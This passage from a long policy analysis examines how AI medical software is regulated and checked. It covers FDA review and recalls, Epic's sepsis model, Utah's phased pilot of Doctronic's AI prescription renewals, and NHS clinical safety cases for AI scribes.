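Testing the software alone is much cheaper, and the American College of Radiology suggested that the FDA consider it for devices used only by people qualified to read the images unaided. But such tests can't show how doctors use the software's results. A tired radiologist may accept a wrong mark, or dismiss a right one after too many false alarms. Foreign data seem acceptable as evidence for software that detects a collapsed lung, which looks much the same in Sydney and Chicago, as long as the maker checks that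 the scanners and patients are similar enough to those in the US.

The FDA had offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes to a device and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan once. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. In 2025, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared had such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs. Harrison.ai welcomed the idea but replied that the plans don't reduce the evidence it needs for a tool that covers many findings.

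In June 2026 the FDA published an order on radiology software, Federal Register document 2026-12166, that wrote an earlier decision into the permanent regulations. In that decision, made in February 2023, the FDA used the De Novo pathway to authorize Caption Health's software for estimating how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, along with a predetermined change control plan. The order doesn't concern Harrison.ai's petition, though it might look like a change of mind, and it left the 510(k) requirement in place for similar devices.

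The order's special controls require makers to test on data independent of the training data, with enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance for each. Makers must also tell users when the device may fail and keep a version history. The Federal Register text sets no minimum accuracy or number of cases, so the FDA judges what is enough.

The matter may not have ended in April. On September 16, 2026, the FDA log listed a Federal Register document with the same title as the notice about Harrison.ai's petition. The title doesn't show whether the agency was formally publishing its refusal or dealing with something new. In November, the FDA gave Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports a Breakthrough Device Designation, as the company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a device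 priority in review, but the maker still has to produce the evidence.

### What recalls reveal

If review before sale lets through bad devices, some should later be recalled. A recall doesn't always remove a device from use, since the maker may just correct its software.

Siontis and colleagues examined 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to the end of August 2024, of which 877 had come through 510(k), according to RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 (4.8%). They recalled devices with no information about clinical studies at a somewhat higher rate than the others, but with only 43 recalled devices to compare, the difference could have been due to chance.

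Another team linked 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls among 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Better tests before sale would probably have caught some of these problems. Others may have appeared because many hospitals first use a device during that year, on equipment and patients that the maker never tested it with.

The figures 43 and 182 differ mostly because the first is a number of recalled devices and the second is a number of recalls, with about three recalls per recalled device. The shares of devices recalled are much closer, at 4.8% and 6.3%. IntuitionLabs reports a third figure, 5.8% of 691 devices.

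The remaining gap could have several causes. The FDA keeps adding older devices to its list, so teams that download it at different times start with different devices. A team that searches the recall records later will also find more recalls. Researchers must also decide whether to count the recall of a scanner that contains AI but was recalled for a faulty part. About a quarter of the 903 products were physical devices with AI software inside, so that choice can affect the total.

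These percentages don't measure how many devices are unsafe, because a recall can happen only after somebody notices a failure. The breast-screening software that misses five extra cancers a year might never appear in the records.

### Software that escapes review

The FDA's requirements apply only to software that it treats as a medical device. That covers a subset of the AI in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A 2016 law excludes some software that gives recommendations to clinicians, provided that the clinicians can review the basis for the recommendations themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

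Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. Epic reported an accuracy, measured as area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

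In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and raised a false alarm for 17% of the others. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would flag 22 of those and miss 44, while also flagging about 159 patients who didn't have it, so roughly one alert in eight would be right.

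Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, as it expects customers to do. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, Epic's developers by billing codes and the Michigan team by clinical criteria. Those differences may explain part of the gap, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would have seen only Epic's figures. Under 510(k) or De Novo, Epic would have had to defend its definition and test data to reviewers before selling. Instead, customers had to check the model themselves, and few hospitals have a research team with the time to examine 38,000 stays.

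Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022, changing the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. That year the FDA issued guidance that treated software raising urgent alarms about sepsis as a medical device. In April 2024 the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis test that uses AI, through its De Novo pathway. Prenosis had to present its evidence to the FDA first.

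The FDA has since loosened its position on other decision software. It previously counted a program as a device if it gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of several options. Such a program can now be sold without review if it meets the agency's other criteria, according to a report quoted by Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), which also suggested that the change could allow unreviewed generative AI for tasks such as summarizing a radiologist's findings.

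The number of options was never a very good measure of risk. A single suggestion with clear reasons can be easier to check than five suggestions without reasons. Risk depends more on whether the doctor or nurse can review the basis for the advice, which varies with the time available. A doctor planning next month's treatment has time to read the sources behind a recommendation, but a nurse responding to an alarm while caring for a dozen patients usually doesn't.

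## Utah: letting AI renew prescriptions in stages

The FDA makes a company produce its evidence before a device goes on sale. In January 2026, Utah instead let the company Doctronic start using a chatbot to renew patients' prescriptions with little evidence about renewals, on condition that a physician approve each one until the results justified less checking.

Utah's legislature made this possible in 2024 with SB 149, which created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it sets aside particular rules for one company for a limited time and monitors the results. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can set aside a rule only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs, and the first trial can last no longer than 12 months.

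The office argues that most of Utah's rules are older than the technology, so a rule can block a useful product that doesn't pose the harm the rule was written to prevent. A trial should give lawmakers evidence on whether to change the rule. If a company doesn't convince the office and the agency, the ordinary law still applies to it. But the office has to both foster innovation and protect the public, a conflict much like that of the federal chief AI officers.

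### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the actual contract, signed in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's Division of Professional Licensing would not treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as the company kept to the contract. It also would not discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being listed as the prescriber on those renewals. Injured patients could still sue, and the office could end the agreement at any time for any reason.

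The AI may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or start a new drug. It can renew about 190 drugs (190, 191 or 192, depending on the report), including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

A patient who is running out of blood pressure pills proves their identity online and photographs the bottle. The AI compares the label with Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if the dose or schedule has changed. Otherwise it asks whether the pills are working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

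Doctronic's proposal relied on its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new patient is a different task from noticing that a regular patient's kidneys have declined since a doctor last reviewed their prescriptions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills first (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). He thought the state was mostly taking the company's word.

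The state did have several medical professionals review the plan before launch, and it adopted many of their suggested changes. Physician approval also partly answers Bressman, because the company can collect the missing data while doctors check the AI's renewals before they reach the pharmacy. But Doctronic could probably have collected much of the same data without a waiver by running the AI on old renewal requests and comparing its answers with physicians' decisions.

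### The three phases

In phase 1, which the contract set at the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase 3, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Every quarter, the company also analyzes the cases that the AI passed to physicians, and every year it analyzes overall performance and outcomes.

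The contract requires a review of every case in phase 2, and the state described the phase in much the same way in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the figure at 10%, which is probably a confusion with phase 3. If physicians checked only 100 of the 1,000 patients, they would find about a tenth of the mistakes.

Accounts also differ on whether the 250 referred to patients or prescriptions. The contract specified patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the original rule as 250 filled prescriptions in total. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If everyone renewed two, 250 prescriptions would come from only 125 patients. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications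 advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions within that group. The office still has to approve the move to phase 2.

The grouping is an improvement. If 2% of renewals were for the blood thinner apixaban, 250 renewals from the whole list would include about five. Even if all five were correct, the error rate for apixaban could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. With separate groups, physicians have to review 250 renewals in each group of closely related drugs. If there were nine groups, the whole list would need 2,250 reviews, or about 190 hours of physicians' time at five minutes each.

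Even if 250 cases contain no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 1,000 renewals in phase 2 would include about 12 serious errors, and physicians would find them only after the prescriptions had gone out. If those 1,000 also had no serious errors, the upper limit would fall to roughly 0.24% for all 1,250. Reviewing the 3,000 cases needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 250 hours, which seems reasonable to ask of a company that hopes to expand across many states.

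Sampling in phase 3 is much less likely to catch rare errors. Suppose the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in ten of them. A 5% sample would include none of the ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would include none in about 35%. At that stage, the state would depend heavily on pharmacists, complaints and patients' health records to find the errors the sample missed.

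### No pass mark for Doctronic

The contract requires the company to measure how many requests the AI approves in phase 1, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no numeric threshold for any of these. The office says that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to the next phase, but the Doctronic contract as signed left the state to decide what was good enough.

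Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion Health, is stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

A company could reach a high agreement rate by having its AI pass every difficult case to a physician, which is safe but saves less work. It could also do so by employing reviewers who don't check carefully. The rate is therefore reliable only if a reviewer with no stake in the result checks it and the physicians sometimes see renewal requests that should be refused.

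### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to physicians, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Physicians judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

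For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would approve 655 and question 65. The second would approve 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 that neither physician would approve. Of the other 280 requests, which the AI would have passed on, about 87 would have been routine enough to renew.

The first physician had asked for more information and might have approved the renewal after getting it, so a physician's question doesn't mean that the AI was dangerously wrong. At about three months, Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no risk, minor risk, or minor-to-moderate risk, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely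 to harm ordinary users.

The 97% figure is generous because the second physician reviewed only cases that the first had questioned. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, no second physician checked it. Two physicians who each approved 91% of cases at random would between them approve 99%, so some of the rise from 91% to 97% would happen by chance. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Testing that properly would require two physicians to review the same randomly chosen cases without seeing each other's answers.

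The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company earns more if the AI moves to the next phase. They may have been honest and still inclined to give a colleague's product the benefit of the doubt. The state has begun an independent review.

The physicians judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered, and independent reviewers who read only the AI's notes would also have this limitation. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the AI didn't discover it, the renewal would look fine to both groups. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what pharmacy records may lack, including lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The memorandum also acknowledges that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's renewals mostly treat.

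Doctronic may also change the AI after the test. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too careful about. That would help the 87 patients in 1,000 who waited for a physician unnecessarily, but mistakes are most likely in these borderline cases, and the phase 1 results come from the cautious version. The contract provides for regular updates but has no rule on when an update should restart the count of 250.

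### The medical board asks the state to stop

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, even though Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The members argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

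Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed. A physician whose patient renews through Doctronic may not hear about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though it sends refill data to Surescripts.

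The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two agencies replied that physicians were approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They cited the AI's questions to patients, the limits on what it could prescribe, and their own power to cancel the agreement, and reminded the board that its role was advisory.

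The reply is convincing for phase 1. If a physician really considers each request, the patient is getting something close to ordinary telehealth with an AI taking the history, and suspending the service would protect few people. The reply applies much less to phases 2 and 3, when renewals no longer need a physician's approval first. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the reviews in phase 1 but objected to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

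Doctronic and the board also faced different burdens of proof. Doctronic has to satisfy the office before each step toward less supervision, and it stays at its current level of supervision if it can't. The board had to persuade the office to stop a trial that had already begun, without having seen the plan in advance and with only an advisory vote. The board would have been in a stronger position before the state signed the agreement in October 2025, when the question was whether to start.

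Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' fears for their income. That may be part of it, since doctors who charge for renewal visits could lose money. But Doctronic also has money at stake, and knowing either side's motives doesn't help estimate how often patients on apixaban have undetected ulcers.

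### What missed medication costs

Going without medication also harms people. The memorandum cites estimates that failing to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Someone with an irregular heartbeat who runs out of apixaban loses protection against stroke, so refusing a renewal can be as dangerous as wrongly granting one. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider to ask for a renewal.

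Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because people also skip medicine when they dislike it, forget it or can't pay for it. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including cost. That would be 37,500 of the 125,000 deaths. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so its share would be roughly 375 deaths a year, and AI renewals would prevent an unknown fraction of them. The estimate also rests on an association between missed pills and death, and people who miss their pills may be sicker or poorer to begin with.

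Utah already lets a pharmacist give a patient an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The office cites this to show that renewing prescriptions on limited information is not new. Some of the patients Doctronic hopes to help therefore already have a way to avoid running out of medication.

These problems are a good reason to run the trial, but a weaker reason to hurry out of phase 1. Patients in phase 1 can already use the service at any hour, but they have to wait for a physician to approve the renewal. That wait does little harm if it lasts a few hours, but much more if it lasts a week. At three months, the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Data on how long patients waited, and how many had run out of pills before they applied, would show how much a longer phase 1 harms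 them.

### Changes to the drug list and the contract

The office responded to some of the criticism. Doctronic can no longer renew flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, or butalbital, a headache drug. In its May memorandum, the office proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician at around 90 days. It also recommended that Doctronic encourage all patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth visit, and record the reason if they declined. The office decided against strictly requiring this because it would shut out many people who have no regular doctor.

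It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under these terms, the company could gain from faster approvals while patients bore most of the cost of mistakes, much as the energy supplier's customers would have. The office now says that companies in the program can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance for the AI's mistakes or cover the cost themselves.

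### The federal regulator

The FDA has so far left the matter to Utah. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press in July 2026 that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

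Some hospital software avoids FDA device review under an exemption for software that advises clinicians. That exemption seems a poor fit for phase 2, when the AI's advice reaches the pharmacy before any clinician sees it. The contract makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits, and the office says its agreements don't limit the FDA's authority. If the FDA doesn't act, nobody outside Utah's government and the company will have to be convinced by the evidence before the AI starts renewing prescriptions by itself.

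### More pilots in October 2026

Other states are copying the sandbox. Arizona and Texas had created their own by January 2026, and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Utah announced three more medical pilots in October. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the pilots could eventually lead to treatment without human review.

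Nolla Health's acne pilot is the first in which AI may start a treatment instead of continuing one. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians will review the AI's work in three stages. Starting a treatment is generally a bigger step than renewing one, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis. But Nolla's AI can prescribe only approved creams and other skin treatments for mild acne. A wrong cream usually causes less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, and the patient can stop using it. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo, and by that measure parts of Doctronic's list look riskier than Nolla's whole pilot.

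The state now also has independent clinicians and a working group from the medical board review proposals, and third-party evaluators will examine new ones. The board can therefore comment before launch, which it could not do with Doctronic. The working group may struggle to keep up, since the state asked the board in its slides for help with about 40 new proposals.

In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal, and the company expected to move to automated refills soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's current policy allows two, but no extension is automatic. If the office doesn't decide, the exemption lapses and the ordinary law on prescribing applies again. By contrast, the law would have treated Harrison.ai's petition to the FDA as approved if the agency had not responded.

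## Safety cases: the NHS rule that the user of a system must also argue it is safe

Utah and the FDA require evidence from the company that makes an AI product. England's publicly funded National Health Service (NHS) also requires it from the hospital or doctor's practice that uses the product. The maker must argue in writing that its software is safe, and the hospital or practice must then argue that the software is safe in its own clinics.

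A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this software is acceptably safe for writing up consultations in our outpatient clinics". Its writers break that into narrower claims, such as "doctors correct serious mistakes before saving a note", until they can support each one with evidence, such as an audit of 300 notes. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim. If all 300 notes came from the skin clinic, for example, they have to explain why heart specialists would correct as many mistakes.

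Under the alternative, a compliance-based approach, a technology counts as safe if its maker has followed specific technical standards, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. Whoever writes a safety case usually has to show that someone has understood every relevant risk and dealt with it sufficiently, including risks the standards don't mention.

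### Piper Alpha

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. The British offshore oil industry had to adopt them after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people on July 6, 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation before running it. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) explains that "goal-setting" regulations would support this. The regulator would set an aim, such as controlling the risk of fire, and each operator would show how its platform met it. Railways and the armed forces also adopted safety cases, and AI developers have adapted the idea for their most capable models.

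From November 30, 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. Operators had to show that they managed safety adequately and had reduced the risks of major accidents as far as reasonably practicable.

This cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report. HSE also saw evidence of a substantial fall in risk, but its figures came from calculations in a limited number of operators' own safety cases. Accident records would have been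 stronger evidence, and HSE was considering a study of them for a later evaluation.

Managers complained about paperwork, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. The NHS similarly requires every hospital to write its own safety case for a product that hundreds of others may already use.

### What the maker and the hospital must each write

The NHS introduced its two standards in 2009. DCB0129 covers makers of health software, and DCB0160 covers organizations that use it. The current texts date from 2018, when NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) extended DCB0160 to medical devices.

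Under DCB0129, the maker looks for ways its product could harm patients, reduces those risks, and repeats the work when it changes the product or learns of an incident. Under DCB0160, the hospital does the same for its own use of the product, from installation until it stops using it. Each keeps a hazard log of what could go wrong and what it has done about it, and writes a clinical safety case report that summarizes the argument and evidence for safety. The maker's report can serve every customer, but the hospital's covers only that hospital.

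The manufacturer and the organisation using the system must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a health or care professional with training in digital safety, who reviews the risks and signs off the product. Top management remains accountable. For offshore installations, the Health and Safety Executive read each safety case and could refuse it. No national body does this for hospital software, so the hospital that wants the product also judges whether its own safety argument is good enough.

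Sources differ on how strictly the NHS requires a safety case. Official NHS advice on a product that doesn't meet the standards is that "you should not adopt it". Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, call both standards legal requirements. But according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must for now "have regard to" them, which generally means considering the standards and having a good reason to depart from them.

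Parliament has made a stricter duty possible. Since July 2025, NHS England has been able to issue standards that health bodies "must comply" with, and since February 2026 these can also bind IT suppliers. The 2018 standards still carry the weaker duty. A consultation on revising them closed on September 11, 2026. In focus groups held beforehand, makers, hospitals and safety officers wanted the standards to stay mandatory, but thought they neglected AI and were too weakly enforced.

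### A hospital adopts an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a hospital that wants one must complete its DCB0160 safety case and hazard log, make sure the supplier has completed DCB0129, and have clinicians approve each draft. These safety rules also apply to pilots, which can last up to four months, whereas a US federal agency can avoid most of its testing duties by running a certified pilot.

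Ben Jeeves, a chief clinical information officer, warns that AI scribes invent things and leave things out. Suppose a hospital with 60,000 outpatient consultations a year is considering a scribe, and its safety officer asks a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist to help write the hazard log. The first hazards they list are an invented symptom and a missed allergy.

The scribe might record chest pain that the patient never mentioned. The maker can measure how often this happens by comparing drafts with recordings. If it found invented symptoms in 10 of 2,000 drafts, or 0.5%, the hospital could expect 300 such drafts a year.

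The number of those that end up in patients' records depends on how many the doctors catch. The hospital could estimate this by planting 50 invented symptoms in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors delete. If they delete 45, about 30 invented symptoms a year would reach the records. With only 50 planted errors, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 65. It could be higher still, because doctors probably read more carefully in an exercise than at the end of a long clinic.

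A missed allergy is harder to notice, because nothing in the draft looks wrong. Suppose patients mention an allergy in 1% of consultations, the scribe omits 3% of those allergies, and doctors spot half of the omissions. Nine notes a year would then lack an allergy that the patient reported.

The danger depends on how the hospital records allergies. If a nurse asks every patient at check-in and enters the answer in the prescribing system, a doctor who later orders penicillin gets a warning even if the scribe's note omits the allergy. If the hospital relies on the scribe to fill in the allergy list, an omission means no warning appears. The same error rate could therefore be a nuisance in one hospital and kill a patient in another. The maker can measure the 3% error rate, but only the hospital can assess how dangerous the omissions are.

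The team scores each hazard by multiplying its severity by the likelihood of harm, each rated from one to five. The hospital requires more work before launch on any hazard that scores above six.

| Hazard log entry | Invented symptom | Missed allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Needless heart tests or a wrong diagnosis | A severe reaction to penicillin |
| Score without controls | 3 × 4 = 12 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
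| Control | Doctor reads and approves every draft | Nurse records allergies at check-in, and the scribe can't change the list |
| Score with the control | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| What the maker can supply | Rate of invented symptoms in test recordings | Rate of omitted allergies in test recordings |
| What the hospital must find out | How many planted errors its doctors delete | Whether nurses really ask every patient |

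The risk scores are judgments, and a team that likes the scribe can halve a score by changing the likelihood from two to one. Writing down the reasons at least lets a critic dispute them. For example, a sceptical pharmacist might visit the clinics and find that nurses skip the allergy question when the queue is long.

After launch, NHS England expects the hospital to collect its own monitoring data, independently of the maker. In six months, about 300 consultations would mention an allergy, and the scribe would leave it out of about nine of those drafts. A random sample of 300 drafts from the whole period would have a 91% chance of including none of the nine. The pharmacist would do better to search the transcripts for words such as "allergic" and "hives" and check the matching drafts. The search can't find an allergy that the scribe misheard, which is more likely with some accents and speech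 disorders, so somebody should also listen to a few recordings.

Reading each draft for a minute would take the hospital's doctors 1,000 hours a year. If the hospital budgets ten seconds a draft in its business case, or 167 hours a year, it shouldn't assume in its safety case that doctors will catch 90% of the mistakes.

If the scribe saves two minutes per consultation even after a proper check, the hospital also loses 500 hours of clinicians' time, or 1,500 appointments of 20 minutes, for every three months it waits. Planting 50 errors and watching a few check-ins should take much less than three months.

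### The regulator leaves basic scribes to hospitals

The hospital's own argument became more important on July 29, 2026, when the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator decided that AI scribes aren't medical devices if they only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to check (MHRA, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it only summarizes but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis".

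Until then, suppliers had to register their scribes as class I devices to join the NHS supplier list, according to the Royal College of Physicians. The college warned that responsibility for errors and omissions would now fall more heavily on clinicians and on trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed, while the technology trade body techUK welcomed the clarity in its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

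The change affects the evidence available before launch less than these reactions suggest. Only devices in class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so makers of class I scribes were already vouching for their own products. Hospitals lose more after launch, because makers of medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. DCB0129 still requires the maker of a basic scribe to respond to incidents it hears about, but the hospital now has to do more of the monitoring.

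The NHS supplier list doesn't replace the regulator. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England only makes preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. NHS England's letter to health service leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), advised boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

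Most of the remaining burden falls on the doctor who approves the draft. Clinicians are professionally responsible for what a scribe records on their behalf, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, describes how the operator of an AI system can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for outputs they didn't create and may not understand well enough to correct. Writing "the doctor checks the draft" in a hazard log settles who will answer for a mistake, but the hospital still has to find out how many mistakes doctors catch.

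### Most NHS software has no safety case

In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations, asking how many digital health tools they used, how many had the maker's safety case, and how many had the hospital's own. Of the tools with usable data, 17.3% had both and 70.1% had neither. The hospital's case was missing for about 78% of tools and the maker's for about 75%.

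These figures cover all kinds of health software, not just AI. They count documents, and a tool without a safety case may still be safe. The estimate of more than 10,000 tools without any safety case is an extrapolation from the 5,982 that organizations reported. Organizations also disagreed about what to count, and the number of tools reported by individual trusts ranged from 3 to 1,115.

One organization said it didn't request the DCB0129 documents when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", and it didn't record whether they had. Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or during further development. Software without a safety case is supposed to stay switched off, but in practice it often runs until something goes wrong.

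Thirteen organizations said every tool they used had both documents, but the largest of them had 50 tools, while the average trust reported 107. If 78% of those 107 lack the hospital's own safety case and each missing case takes five working days to write, one safety officer would need nearly two years to catch up. NHS England asked in a consultation whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements. That would let a trust spend more time on the safety case for an AI scribe than on the one for a room-booking system.

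The officers may also be underprepared. Oskrochi and colleagues estimate, from their own experience in the field, that officers usually get nine to 12 hours of training, much of it online. After that training, an officer may have to tell a chief executive that a popular product isn't ready.

### Nimrod: a safety case that missed the fatal risk

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, which *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish".

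Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, recounts in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although nobody had properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

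Much of this followed from an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military safety cases generally. The people who wrote them set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe, and auditors checked whether they had followed the process rather than whether the argument was sound.

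Similarly, a council of NHS clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that systems which had run for many years without problems probably carried less risk. NHS England's questionnaire offered "proven in-use" as one possible way to justify old systems. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree with the council and cite QRISK2, which calculates patients' heart risk. Coding errors in one supplier's version lasted seven years and affected up to 270,000 people. Years of use are good evidence only if somebody was looking for failures during that time.

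Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", shorten them, write them in-house, and give front-line staff a major role. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave (2009), *Nimrod Review*. The safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly advised people writing safety cases to argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and to point out where more work is needed. Under this advice, the hospital would report that doctors missed five of 50 planted errors when using its scribe and explain what it will do about it.

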